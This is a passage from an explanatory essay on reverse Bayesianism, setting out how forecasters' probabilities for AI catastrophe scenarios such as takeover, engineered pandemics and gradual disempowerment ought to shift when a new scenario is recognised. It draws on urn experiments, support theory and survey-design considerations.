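*Dynamic Awareness* (Halpern and Piermont, 2020) gives a better account of the second step. Suppose Ann thinks she understands a situation completely, and concludes that Ben is irrational because he does things that make no sense to her. Then she becomes aware of a consideration she had missed. She now knows that her understanding was incomplete, so Ben may have had reasons she couldn't see, and she becomes less sure that he is irrational. Her evidence is that there was something to discover. Halpern and Piermont present this as a reason to doubt reverse Bayesianism,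 but it also helps the defender, because it identifies something that Ann learned. Similarly, a forecaster who believed they had listed every route to an AI catastrophe, and then read about another, might reasonably give more probability to "other".

However, the two-step reply could make the rule untestable. If a defender can attribute any change in the ratios to unobserved learning, no pair of before-and-after estimates could count against the rule. Two later extensions of the theory are attempts to specify how learning can affect the ratios.

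#### Discoveries that rule out an old possibility

*Reverse Bayesianism: A Generalization* (Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø, 2020) covers discoveries that show an old possibility to be impossible. For example, an injured athlete is deciding whether to take a painkiller. Without it, they are sure to miss next month's competition but be ready within a year. With it, they see a 50% chance of being ready next month. They then discover that the drug is highly addictive. This adds the possibility that taking it will stop them from ever competing again, and eliminates the possibility that they will be ready next month.

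The generalised rule preserves ratios only among the old possibilities that survive. The athlete started with two and has one left, so there is no ratio to preserve and the rule doesn't constrain the new probabilities. It does constrain them when at least two old possibilities survive. For example, a forecaster who became convinced that no single AI system could ever pull far ahead of the others would reduce the probability of sudden takeover to zero and keep the ratios among the remaining scenarios.

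Few forecasters reduce a scenario to zero, though, and the generalised rule doesn't allow someone to cut takeover from 8% to 5% while leaving the other estimates unchanged. The stated justification is that evidence can falsify a hypothesis but can otherwise only support it, so people should keep their relative beliefs unless a hypothesis is falsified. This is hard to accept as a general principle, because ordinary evidence often makes one hypothesis more likely than another without refuting either.

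The same paper suggests observing the two steps separately by asking for a person's odds immediately after the discovery and again after a delay. If the person drops the old possibility only the second time, they first became aware and then updated. The timing can also affect decisions. An athlete who has heard that the drug might end their career, but hasn't yet realised that it rules out next month, may still choose to take it.

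#### Evidence nobody had foreseen

Piermont's rule of extending the old probabilities and then conditioning allows for weaker evidence. We can't observe the intermediate probabilities, if the person has any, but Piermont proves that the rule is equivalent to a condition on the credences before and after, unless the person had considered the evidence impossible. If the evidence is compatible with every version of an old possibility E, then E cannot become less likely relative to any other old possibility F. If it is also compatible with every version of F, their ratio must stay the same.

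In his disease example, the doctor rules out one variant of disease C. Suppose the patient had previously preferred insurance against "A or B" to insurance against C at given prices. Switching to insurance against C after learning this would violate the rule, so the rule has testable consequences.

Testing the rule on forecasts requires a record of what the forecaster's evidence excluded. Piermont's model treats every discovery as a refinement, so a new AI scenario has to come from inside an old category, such as "other" or "no catastrophe". If the forecaster still gives every item on the enlarged list some probability, then as far as the list shows, the evidence excluded nothing, and each old category should keep its exact probability. If those probabilities change, a defender of the rule can still say that the evidence excluded something the list doesn't separate out, such as futures in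 which AI progress stalls.

#### Two further doubts

A 2018 critique by Christopher Chambers and Takashi Hayashi concerns the theory's empirical content, meaning which observable choices it rules out. Schipper judges that the critique applies to how Karni and Vierø construct possibilities, not to reverse Bayesianism itself. In their construction, a complete possibility specifies what every available action would lead to. An athlete who takes the painkiller never finds out what would have happened without it, so nobody can fully settle a bet on such a possibility. Credences in AI scenarios don't depend on this construction.

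Schipper questions how much people should trust their old credences once they know they formed them from an incomplete list. He wants a more flexible rule, as do others, and cites a 2022 generalisation by Dominiak and Tserenjigmid and another by Piermont. His model allows for several sets of credences.

Suppose a person is 90% confident in a view on which A and B are equally likely, and 10% confident in a view on which A is twice as likely as B. They always act on the view they find most probable. They then become aware of a new distinction, and see ten equally plausible ways to extend the first view to cover it but only one way to extend the second. Each extension of the first view gets 9%, while the extension of the second keeps 10% and becomes the most probable. The ratio of A to B they act on rises from 1 to 2, although every step in the revision followed reverse Bayesianism.

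The jump depends on the person choosing one view over the other. If they had averaged the two, A's probability would have been about 51.7% both before and after. Still, some forecasters probably reason from one favoured picture of how AI will develop, and a new scenario could lead them to switch to another.

### Two AI cases

In the following invented cases, the new scenario gets about 10% so that the changes are easy to see. A forecaster gives 8% to a sudden AI takeover and 4% to a pandemic that terrorists engineer with the help of AI. Each figure is the probability that, of the catastrophes on the list, only that one happens.

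In the first case, the forecaster realises that an AI component in a military early-warning system could mistake a false signal for an attack and start a nuclear war. The accident requires neither a superhuman AI nor a terrorist who knows biology. Suppose the forecaster also thinks the accident is equally likely whichever other outcome would have happened without it. Then adding the accident lowers the probability of each other outcome by a tenth, leaving takeover at 7.2% and the pandemic at 3.6%. The ratio stays at 2, and the forecaster has no obvious reason to change it.

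In the second case, the new scenario is gradual disempowerment. Like takeover, and unlike the pandemic, it requires AI that is better than people at nearly everything. The forecaster puts the chance that someone builds such AI at 50%, and thinks the pandemic is equally likely whether or not anyone does.

Thinking of gradual disempowerment is no reason to believe that such AI is more likely, just as the Stonehenge design is no reason to expect tails. So the premise should stay at 50%, and the new scenario's ten percentage points should all come from futures in which the premise is true. The probability of everything else in those futures falls by a fifth, which takes takeover from 8% to 6.4%. The pandemic had two points in futures with such AI and two in futures without it, so it falls only from 4% to 3.6%. The ratio of takeover to pandemic drops from 2 to about 1.8.

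If the forecaster had instead scaled down the probabilities of all the earlier scenarios by the same proportion, the probability of such AI would have risen from 50% to 55%. Merely imagining one more thing that could go wrong with it would have made them more confident that it was coming.

The ratio of takeover to pandemic risk can also rise. Suppose the article that introduced gradual disempowerment also persuaded the forecaster that such AI is 75% likely. If the new scenario still accounts for a fifth of the futures that contain such AI, the probability of takeover rises to 9.6% and that of the pandemic falls to 3.4%.

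A new scenario can also prevent an old one by happening first. Suppose the forecaster expects the pandemic in the early 2030s, if it happens, and a takeover no earlier than the 2040s. They now recognise that a small group could use AI to stage a coup in the mid-2030s, and believe that the winners would shut down all other advanced AI to protect their position. If there is a 10% chance of a coup in any future that hasn't already had the pandemic, takeover loses a tenth of its probability, while the pandemic's probability stays the same.

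| New scenario | Takeover | Pandemic | New scenario's probability | Takeover to pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any discovery | 8% | 4% | not on the list | 2 |
| Nuclear accident with no bearing on either | 7.2% | 3.6% | 10% | 2 |
| Gradual disempowerment, premise stays at 50% | 6.4% | 3.6% | 10% | 1.8 |
| Gradual disempowerment, premise rises to 75% | 9.6% | 3.4% | 15% | 2.8 |
| Coup that would prevent a takeover | 7.2% | 4% | 9.6% | 1.8 |

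The coup looks like displacement, yet the forecaster has only taken account of the order in which things could happen.

Most of the five published scenarios probably resemble the second case more than the first, because they assume AI far more capable than today's. When every old scenario depends on the same premise, their ratios to one another can stay fixed while total risk differs from what full rescaling would give. Suppose the forecaster's total risk is 15%, all of it in the 50% of futures with such AI. If a new scenario needs the same premise and gets 10%, total risk rises to 22%, compared with 23.5% under full rescaling. The rise is smaller when the shared premise is less probable. Under rescaling within catastrophe, total risk wouldn't rise at all, so a forecaster can end up anywhere between that result and full rescaling, depending on what they hold fixed.

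### What a departure would show about rationality

A fall in a forecaster's ratio of takeover to pandemic from 2 to 1.8 doesn't by itself show irrationality. A critic would have to establish that the forecaster considered the new scenario irrelevant to the comparison, that both categories still meant the same thing, and that the forecaster had learned nothing else relevant in the meantime. If all three conditions held in the nuclear accident case and takeover still fell to 4% while the pandemic stayed at 3.6%, the revision would be hard to defend. Published estimates rarely include enough detail to establish any of these conditions.

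Conforming to reverse Bayesianism is also weak evidence that a forecaster revised their estimates well. The forecaster who rescaled everything after reading about gradual disempowerment kept the ratio at exactly 2, but the rescaling raised their credence in superhuman AI for no good reason.

In the abstract of a talk at Stockholm University, Stefánsson argues that rationality hardly restricts how people respond when their awareness actually grows, but strictly limits how they can expect to respond to growth they anticipate. For example, a forecaster who is sure that next year's new scenarios will make takeover look more likely relative to the pandemic seems to have a reason to raise takeover's relative probability now. One revision can't reveal a failure to do this, but a long series of revisions in the same direction might.

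## How do people revise when a new possibility appears in an experiment?

When a new possibility appears in a laboratory experiment, people on average keep the ratios among the old possibilities roughly constant, as reverse Bayesianism predicts. Many individuals do change their ratios, usually slightly, but these changes mostly cancel out across the group. The main evidence comes from Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2025), *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events*, which is the published version of the working paper used for the example of the urn with black, white and red marbles.

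Laboratory experiments avoid much of the difficulty with published forecasts because experimenters control what participants learn. Experimenters can introduce a new possibility while making it clear that the old ones have not changed.

### An urn with a surprise prize

For their first experiment, Becker and colleagues recruited 344 participants in Heidelberg and Karlsruhe. An urn held 60 balls, 24 marked 80 and 36 marked 190. The numbers were prizes in tokens worth five euro cents each, so a ball was worth €4 or €9.50. Participants, who didn't know the proportions, watched 20 draws with replacement and then estimated the probability of each prize.

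The experimenters next brought out a second urn that they had kept hidden. It held 15 balls, all marked with the same new prize. An assistant drew one and showed it to everyone, and the experimenters emptied the second urn into the first. Participants then estimated the probabilities of all three prizes without being told how many balls the second urn had held. The true probability of the new prize was 20%. The true probabilities of the old prizes fell from 40% and 60% to 32% and 48%, so their ratio stayed at 2 to 3.

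Participants had a financial reason to report what they believed. For each estimate that counted towards payment, a computer picked a random number between 0 and 1. If the estimate was at least as high as that number, the participant played for the prize at its true probability in the urn. Otherwise, the random number became their chance of winning it. Someone who overstated a prize's probability could therefore miss a random chance better than the urn's, and someone who understated it could get a random chance worse than the urn's.

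Becker and colleagues ran four versions of the experiment, each pairing one of two new prizes with one of two kinds of surprise. The new prize was either 15 tokens, less than both old prizes, or 375 tokens, more than both. In the "information surprise", participants were told that the first urn held exactly two prizes and were given no hint that this might change. In the "payment surprise", they were warned that new prizes might appear at any point, and the new prize immediately affected what an earlier decision could pay. Ideally, a surprise would come without warning and also affect payment at once, but Becker and colleagues thought this would amount to deception, so each version had only one of the two features.

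The two new prizes also allow a check for displacement, in which participants take a new prize's probability mainly from the old prize it resembles. Of the old prizes, 80 and 190 tokens, the new prize of 15 is closer to 80 and the new prize of 375 is closer to 190. Displacement would therefore have moved the ratio of the old prizes' probabilities in opposite directions in the low-prize and high-prize versions.

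| Version | Size of average change in ratio | Corrected p-value | Bayes factor | Kept ratio exactly | Moved it one way | Moved it the other way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information surprise, low prize | 0.007 | 1.000 | 14.8 | 23 | 23 | 29 |
| Information surprise, high prize | 0.039 | 1.000 | 6.6 | 12 | 32 | 31 |
| Payment surprise, low prize | 0.016 | 1.000 | 9.7 | 23 | 37 | 33 |
| Payment surprise, high prize | 0.007 | 0.043 | 16.4 | 10 | 61 | 29 |

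The ratio in the table is the estimate for the 80-token prize divided by the estimate for the 190-token prize. Its true value was 0.67 throughout. The p-values come from a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the individual changes by size and checks whether the rises and falls balance. Becker and colleagues corrected the p-values for running four tests. The Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses, "no average change" and "some average change", predict the data. The researchers treat a Bayes factor above 3 as strong evidence for no change, and it is above 3 in all four versions.

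In one version of the experiment, the signed-rank test still rejected constant ratios. Of the 100 people who had a warning and then saw the high prize, 61 moved the ratio in one direction and 29 in the other. Yet this group also had the largest Bayes factor in favour of no change. The two results are compatible because the Bayes factor depends on the average change, whereas the signed-rank test depends on the balance of rises and falls. Becker and colleagues suggest that many people in this group made very small changes in the same direction. If so, they departed from the rule, but by too little to matter for most purposes.

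The Bayes factors are weaker evidence for "no average change" than they look. The "some average change" hypothesis puts half its weight on averages larger than one standard deviation of the individual changes, which would be an enormous effect here. So the Bayes factors would also favour "no average change" if there were a small but systematic departure.

The confidence intervals favour proportional cuts over equal ones, though not by a wide margin. Suppose someone gives two prizes probabilities of 40% and 60%, then lowers both to make room for a new possibility. Cutting each by a fifth keeps their ratio at 0.67, while taking ten percentage points from each lowers it to 0.60. An average change of that size lies just outside the 95% confidence interval in at least three of the four versions.

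### Individuals and averages

Only 68 of the 343 people in the table, or 20%, kept the ratio of their two old estimates exactly constant. Six left both estimates unchanged, and the other 62 changed both in proportion.

The confidence intervals in Becker and colleagues' paper describe the uncertainty about the average, although the paper at one point interprets them as showing that 95% of participants deviated very little. Individuals varied much more than that. The width of the intervals implies a standard deviation of roughly 0.2 to 0.4 across participants, which is large next to a ratio of 0.67. A few extreme answers account for some of this variation, since most individual changes were close to zero.

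Rounding probably also explains some of the change in ratios. Someone who thinks in steps of ten percentage points might go from 40% and 60% to 30% and 50% without thinking that one old prize had become less likely relative to the other. Difficulty with the arithmetic seems a less likely explanation, because participants' scores on a short test of abstract reasoning had no significant relationship with how far their ratios moved.

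The average can therefore follow a rule that most members of the group don't follow exactly. If the median estimates of a group of AI forecasters kept the same ratios after a new scenario appeared, the typical forecaster might still not have rescaled. A single forecaster whose ratio drifted from 2 to 1.8 would not be unusual by the standards of this experiment.

The experiment provides little evidence about the catch-all, because hardly anyone had one. Participants' estimates didn't have to add up to 100%, so any shortfall could serve as an implicit probability for prizes they had not seen. Before the surprise, 327 of the 344 participants left no shortfall. Even among the 193 who had just heard that new prizes might arrive, 182 gave the two known prizes the full 100%. After the surprise, only the group that had been warned and then saw the low prize left a statistically significant amount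 of room for further prizes, and only 16 of the 93 people in that group left any.

But the warning did seem to affect how people valued the gamble. Becker and colleagues asked participants for the lowest price at which they would sell a draw from the urn. Before the second urn appeared, people with a warning asked for about 137 tokens on average, and people without one asked for about 110. The experimenters' interpretation is that people's hope about the unknown outweighed their fear, although they add that sellers tend to ask more for uncertain gambles anyway. Either way, a person whose listed probabilities add up to 100% may still be allowing for surprises. The same could be true of a forecaster whose named scenarios add up to their total risk estimate.

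### Colours nobody has seen yet

Participants in the second experiment estimated the catch-all directly. The experiment had 174 participants at the University of Warwick instead of the planned 300, because the COVID-19 pandemic interrupted it. Each participant drew 30 marbles, with replacement, from each of four virtual urns. They knew that each urn held 100 marbles, but not which colours or how many colours it contained. After every draw, they estimated how many marbles the urn held of each colour they had seen, and how many it held of all unseen colours combined.

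The urns held marbles of two, three or four colours, some of them rare. The last urn had 48, 28, 12 and 12 marbles of its four colours, so a participant could easily draw ten or more marbles before seeing the fourth colour.

Becker and colleagues compared the ratios of known colours just before and just after a third or fourth colour appeared. None of the nine comparisons showed a significant change after correction for multiple testing, although two would have been significant without the correction (p = 0.008 and p = 0.033). Support for constant ratios was weaker than in the first experiment, with Bayes factors from 1.6 to 9.5, two of them below 3. For a 2023 conference talk, Becker and colleagues pooled the comparisons for the fourth colour in the first urn. The Bayes factor was 1.5, which is close to uninformative. The confidence interval excluded zero, but the corrected p-value was 0.28.

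The individual changes may also follow a pattern. Each ratio divides a participant's estimate for the known colour they thought more common by their estimate for the one they thought less common. In all nine comparisons, more people lowered this ratio than raised it, so the estimates tended to move slightly closer to equal. This may mean little, because the comparisons share participants and because the experimenters chose the "more common" colour using the last estimate before the surprise. If that estimate was high by accident, the participant's next estimate would tend to be lower whatever marble came up.

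### Where the new colour's probability came from

The third colour gives the clearest view of what individuals did, since there were only two known colours to revise. Across the three sets of draws in which it appeared, there are 427 before-and-after comparisons:

| Response to the third colour | Comparisons | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Left both known colours unchanged | 116 | 27% |
| Revised both and kept their ratio exactly | 77 | 18% |
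| Changed the ratio | 234 | 55% |

If their estimates still added up to 100 marbles, the people in the first row must have taken the new colour's marbles from the catch-all, their allowance for unseen colours. The people in the second row rescaled at least the known colours. Both groups count as following reverse Bayesianism in a test that covers only the known colours, although the two patterns gave different totals in the AI example, 15% and 16.7%. Participants could press a button to re-enter their previous estimate, which may have increased the number of people in the first row.

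The averages give a different impression. When the fourth colour appeared in the last urn, the three known colours lost 4.6, 3.0 and 2.6 marbles, while the allowance for unseen colours fell by only 1.3. The following table compares these averages with two of the patterns from the AI example, taking as given that the new colour gets 11.5:

| Average estimates, out of 100 marbles | Known colours together | Unseen colours | New colour |
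|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fourth colour | 87.0 | 13.0 | not yet seen |
| After the fourth colour | 76.8 | 11.7 | 11.5 |
| Prediction of full rescaling | 77.0 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| Prediction of a draw on the catch-all | 87.0 | 1.5 | 11.5 |

On average, the group came very close to full rescaling, reducing its allowance for unseen colours in about the same proportion as everything else. The averages for the first urn are a little further off but still much closer to full rescaling than to a draw on the catch-all. Individuals varied far more. In the last urn, 57 people lowered their allowance for unseen colours when the fourth colour appeared, 27 raised it and 80 left it unchanged. So a group's average can look like one pattern of revision even when its members follow several.

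All three responses are consistent with Karni and Vierø's extended theory, in which the residual consequence can lose, gain or keep probability. But over a whole urn, the allowance for unseen colours mostly shrank. After controlling for other factors, Becker and colleagues found that it fell by about 0.75 marbles with each draw and by a further 8.4 with each new colour. About a third of participants still expected another colour after the thirtieth draw.

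Surprises in one urn did not make people expect more surprises in the next. Half the participants had four colours in their first urn and half had two, but both groups made similar allowances for unseen colours afterwards. This could be sensible, since one urn was no guide to another. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that a forecaster who has already added several AI scenarios will make a larger allowance for further ones.

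### When the old urn itself might have changed

Reverse Bayesianism is awkward to test because it predicts that the ratios between the probabilities of the old possibilities won't change. Someone who carefully rescales every estimate and someone who ignores the old possibilities can both end up with the same ratios as before. *Elicitation of beliefs in light of decision environment changes* (Becker, 2023), the registration of a follow-up experiment, gives this as the reason for running it. Because constant ratios were indistinguishable from a null result, the experimenters wanted a setting in which attentive people would have grounds to change them.

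The follow-up had 241 participants, who drew 40 marbles from each of three virtual urns. This time an urn's composition could change after the thirtieth draw in the first urn, the twentieth in the second and the tenth in the third. Participants knew when a change became possible but not whether it had happened. Half of them also learned that any new mixture would consist of five equally common colours.

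Suppose someone in the second group has estimated 53 marbles of one colour and 35 of another, then comes to think there is a 50% chance that the urn has changed to a mixture that includes 20 of each. Their best estimates become 36.5 and 27.5, and the ratio falls from 1.5 to 1.3. Once they are sure of the change, the ratio should fall to 1, since keeping the old one would mean ignoring what they had been told.

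Becker and colleagues found that when such a change was possible, participants eventually abandoned their model of the old urn and adopted a completely different one. This makes it harder to dismiss the stable ratios in the earlier experiments as inattention, since people in a similar task did revise their ratios when they had a reason to. It doesn't show whether participants in the earlier experiments consciously preserved the ratios or merely behaved as if they did, and Becker and colleagues leave that question open.

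If a new AI scenario makes forecasters think they had misunderstood how AI would develop, they have no reason to keep the old ratios, much like participants who suspect that the urn has changed.

### The unpacking effect

Participants in the second experiment may also have shown a bias that matters for total risk. A new colour belongs to the category of unseen colours until it is drawn. If participants learned nothing from the draw about the size of that category, their estimates for the new colour and for the colours still unseen should add up to their old estimate for unseen colours. The sum was consistently larger, averaging 1.2 to 1.5 times the old estimate when the second colour appeared, 1.5 to 2.0 times for the third and 2.2 to 2.3 times for the fourth.

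Becker and colleagues attribute much of this to the unpacking effect, the tendency to give a category more probability when its parts are listed separately. Part of the increase could be rational learning, because drawing a green marble is evidence that there were more unseen colours than people had thought. But they expect learning to matter less as the draws go on, whereas the excess grew with each new colour.

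This reasoning isn't convincing, because a person with no bias can show the same growth. In the earlier example of De Morgan's rule, a green ball drawn after three others raised the combined probability of green and any further new colour from 1/4 to 2/5, a factor of 1.6. Drawing green for the first time after ten draws would raise it from 1/11 to 2/12, a factor of about 1.8. This factor approaches 2 as the number of earlier draws grows, even though the absolute change shrinks.

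The multiples for the fourth colour are above 2, but they are averages of individual multiples, which people with tiny old estimates can greatly raise. Dividing the group's average new estimate by its average old estimate instead gives 1.4 in the first urn and 1.8 in the last.

Full rescaling also produces an excess. If every old estimate, including the one for unseen colours, shrinks by the proportion that goes to the new colour, the new colour and the remaining unseen colours must together exceed the old estimate for unseen colours. In the last urn, the average revision looked like almost perfect full rescaling, and it raised the combined figure from 13 to 23.2. This revision follows a rule if green was a new possibility, but it is an error if green had been part of "unseen colours" all along.

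#### Fault trees

The better evidence for unpacking comes from studies in which people learn nothing new and only the description changes. The classic study is Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein's *Fault Trees* (1978). A fault tree sorts the things that could go wrong with a system into branches. A tree for a car that won't start might have branches for the battery, the fuel system and, last, "all other problems". The trees in the study had between four and eight branches.

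Fischhoff and colleagues found that people were quite insensitive to what a fault tree left out. When a branch was missing, its probability should have moved to "all other problems", but mostly it didn't. Splitting one branch into two also made that part of the tree seem more important. But extra detail alone had only small effects, so the study did not show that a longer description always raises a probability.

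Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault Trees?*, examined why people assign too little probability to the "all other problems" branch of a fault tree. They tested three explanations. People may fail to think of the missing causes, they may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or they may trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important. They found that failing to think of missing causes was a broad threat to likelihood estimates, and that uncertainty about where causes belong could make it worse.

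If a forecaster put 3% on "other" because no further scenarios came to mind, the 3% may have been too low. A longer list that raises their total risk estimate may bring it closer to what they would have said after more thought. The unpacking effect means that people give different answers when the same event is described in two ways, but it doesn't establish which answer is better.

#### Support theory

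Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, turned findings of this kind into a general account of probability judgement. In their theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. Each description has some amount of support, meaning how strong the case for it seems to the person judging it. The judged probability of description A as against description B is:

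P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Here s stands for support. The important assumption is that a general description has no more support than its parts have in total when listed separately. Someone who reads "AI causes a catastrophe" may think of only one story, but someone who reads a list of four scenarios thinks of four.

Suppose the support for "AI causes a catastrophe" is 15 and the support for "no catastrophe" is 85, so the judged probability of catastrophe is 15%. If someone unpacks "AI causes a catastrophe" into a list of named scenarios and "other", whose supports add up to 20, the judged probability rises to 20/105, or 19%. If they instead unpack "no catastrophe" into the ways things could go well, and its support rises to 100, the judged probability of catastrophe falls to 15/115, or 13%. Tversky and Koehler report experiments confirming that unpacking a hypothesis raises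 its judged probability and unpacking the alternative lowers it.

They also found that evidence compatible with several hypotheses makes the excess larger. A sudden improvement in AI capabilities could seem to support takeover, coups and gradual disempowerment at once, so a person judging them one at a time might raise the three estimates by more in total than their combined probability should rise. The excess was smaller when people judged frequencies than when they judged probabilities. Becker's participants estimated numbers of marbles, which are closer to frequencies, while AI forecasters usually state the probability of a single event.

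#### How the list is divided

Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, showed that people's probabilities lean towards an equal split among whatever events the questioner lists, so the probabilities depend on how many events are listed. Fox and Clemen suggest that people start by giving every listed event the same probability and then adjust too little.

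The forecaster with a total risk of 15% can illustrate this. Suppose their stated probabilities are a weighted average, with a weight of 90% on their considered view and 10% on an equal split. Their considered view stays the same throughout, and any new scenario in it comes out of "other":

| What the question lists | Stated total risk | Stated ratio of A to B |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, no catastrophe | 18.5% | not asked |
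| A, B, other, no catastrophe | 21.0% | 1.59 |
| A, B, new scenario, other, no catastrophe | 21.5% | 1.64 |

The considered ratio of A to B is 2 in every row. Just replacing one question about catastrophe with a list of four kinds raises the stated total by three percentage points, more than the 1.7 points that full rescaling added when the new scenario got 2%. The longer list also changes the stated ratio between two old scenarios, even though the forecaster has learned nothing about either. The weights here are invented, and a real forecaster might rely less on the equal split.

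These effects can persist when money is at stake. Becker and colleagues cite a 2013 study of market prices by Ulrich Sonnemann, Colin Camerer and others, which also found that the prices of a category's parts often add up to more than the price of the category presented whole.

Estimates of total risk can therefore rise because the questions changed, even if nobody has changed their mind. For example, a survey might use one question about "AI catastrophe" one year and add up the answers for five named scenarios the next. Recognising a new scenario could have a similar effect even if the survey stays the same, because a person who has just read about gradual disempowerment may now think of it whenever someone asks about catastrophe. A higher answer could then reflect a real revision, a more vivid description or both.

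### From marbles to AI

The urns are a favourable setting for reverse Bayesianism. In the first experiment, participants could work out from the instructions that the old balls were unchanged, so they had no good reason to favour one old prize over the other. AI scenarios rarely allow such clean comparisons because they overlap and share premises. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that a new prize or colour is easy to understand once it has appeared, and they suggest testing the rule on events that are harder to fit into existing beliefs.

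The experiments also made it unusually easy to be consistent. Participants were students who gave both sets of estimates in one session, and in the second experiment they could see all their earlier draws on screen. A forecaster who revises an estimate two years later may not remember the old ratios or how they had defined each category.

The urns also had no equivalent of "no catastrophe". Every colour was the same kind of outcome, and participants had no reason to group some colours and hold their total probability fixed. Rescaling within catastrophe requires holding such a total fixed, so the experiments didn't test it. Participants' average revisions resemble full rescaling, but people might behave differently if they had first settled on the chance of drawing any bad colour.

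The most important difference is how participants discovered the new possibility. They saw a ball with a new number or drew a marble of a new colour, which proved that the new possibility was real and could come up again. A reader of a paper on gradual disempowerment sees only a description of something that has not happened, and can reasonably decide that it deserves almost no probability. The experiments are therefore some guide to the ratios among the old scenarios, but hardly any guide to how much probability a new AI scenario should get.

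## What data would a fair test need?

A fair test of reverse Bayesianism would ask people for their probabilities before and after they learned of a new AI scenario. It would also question similar people who hadn't learned of it, at the same two times. The test needs:

- estimates from the same people at both times
- evidence that the scenario was new to them
- scenarios that exclude one another and keep the same definitions
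- probabilities for "other" and for "no catastrophe"
- a comparison group that did not meet the new scenario

### The same people at both times

The rule applies to one person's credences, and a group's medians can seem to break it when every member obeys it. Suppose three forecasters each rescale fully but give the new scenario different probabilities:

| Forecaster | New scenario | A before | B before | A after | B after | A to B, before and after |
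|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 8% | 2% | 6% | 1.5% | 4 and 4 |
| 2 | 5% | 4% | 4% | 3.8% | 3.8% | 1 and 1 |
| 3 | 10% | 20% | 5% | 18% | 4.5% | 4 and 4 |
| Median estimate | 10% | 8% | 4% | 6% | 3.8% | 2 and 1.6 |

No forecaster's ratio of A to B has changed, but the ratio of the medians falls from 2 to about 1.6, as if the new scenario had displaced A more than B. This happens because the median for A comes from forecaster 1, who makes a large cut, and the median for B comes from forecaster 2, who makes a small one. If all three forecasters had given the new scenario the same probability, the ratio of the medians would have stayed at 2.

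Arithmetic means can mislead in the same way, but geometric means avoid the problem if the same people answer both times. In this example, the geometric mean of A is 2.5 times that of B both before and after.

In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) followed the same people, matching 89 audience members' answers from before and after a Harvard talk that Soares gave on the danger of superhuman AI. But they asked only about total risk, so there are no scenario ratios to compare. People also answered by choosing one of seven ranges, so someone who went from 45% to 55% would have chosen 40–60% both times. The median could move only in whole ranges, so it rose from 40–60% to 60–80%, although the mean (taking the middle of each range) rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%.

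### Whether the scenario was new

Asking people whether they have heard of gradual disempowerment introduces them to it, so a researcher can't simply ask at the start. Kestin and Soares asked about prior familiarity after the event, which avoids the problem but relies on people remembering what they knew an hour earlier.

Recognising a term is also different from having considered the possibility it describes. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts about "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. Of these experts, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Yet 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, so some evidently had the idea without knowing what the term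 meant.

It would be better to begin with an open question, such as "In what ways could AI cause a catastrophe?" *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025) used the harms that people named as a measure of awareness. People in the control group mostly named damage to health, loss of services and breaches of privacy. Only people who had discussed a story about the technology named political and civic harms. People may leave out a harm they have already thought of, so a careful study would include a direct question about familiarity after collecting the final probabilities.

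### Which probabilities to collect

Each scenario needs a written definition that doesn't change between the two questionnaires, and the test needs a rule for cases that fit two scenarios. For example, the rule could classify a catastrophe by whoever first took control, so a coup whose leader later loses power to the AI would count as a coup. Saying in the first questionnaire where the new scenario belongs would reveal it, but researchers can use the second to ask each person which old category, if any, they would have put it in. The answers would help to distinguish displacement from a refinement of "misuse".

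The probabilities must also cover every outcome and add up to 100%. A test can't detect probability moving from the catch-all "other" to a new scenario without a figure for "other", and it also needs a figure for "no catastrophe" to distinguish full rescaling, addition and rescaling within catastrophe. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* divided probability among five scenarios and "other", but these cover only catastrophes. Surveys of total risk don't divide it among scenarios. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, regretted taking part in such a survey because it asked about extinction "without specifying by which mechanism".

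A fair test needs probabilities rather than ratings, because ratings can all rise together. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, showed people news headlines about AI and then asked them to rate various risks. In the first of their three studies, headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 on a five-point scale and ratings for immediate harms by 0.18. If the probabilities of exclusive outcomes must add up to 100%, one can rise only if another falls, and reverse Bayesianism is a claim about which ones fall.

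### A comparison group

People's answers shift between two sittings even if nothing relevant has happened. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports a poll that asked Americans to estimate the total risk from AI, showed each of them one of eleven arguments, and asked again. One argument, the control, said only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. People found it about as compelling as the real arguments, and it had similar apparent effects on their estimates. Without the control, readers could easily have attributed any change to the arguments.

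A comparison group also hears the same news as everyone else. Subtracting its average change from the other group's removes whatever affected both.

### Why use log ratios?

The natural test statistic is the change in the logarithm of a ratio. For one person and two old possibilities:

change = ln(A_new / B_new) − ln(A_old / B_old)

A change of zero means the ratio stayed the same. Full rescaling multiplies A and B by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio, so the test works even if people give the new scenario different probabilities. The test statistic for a group is the average change divided by its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the changes divided by the square root of the number of people.

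The statistician John Aitchison developed log-ratio methods for compositional data, which describe the parts of a whole, such as the percentages of minerals in a rock. If a forecaster adds a scenario at 10%, the estimates for the existing scenarios have to fall by ten points in total, so we can learn little about scenario A from a fall in its percentage. The ratio of A to another existing scenario, B, avoids this problem, and it is the same whether A and B are given as probabilities or conditional shares.

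The logarithm treats doubling and halving a ratio as equal and opposite changes. Suppose one person's ratio of A to B goes from 2 to 4 and another's goes from 2 to 1. The average ratio of A to B rises from 2 to 2.5, but the average ratio of B to A also rises, from 0.5 to 0.625, so each scenario seems to have gained on the other. In logarithms the two people's changes are +0.69 and −0.69, which average to zero.

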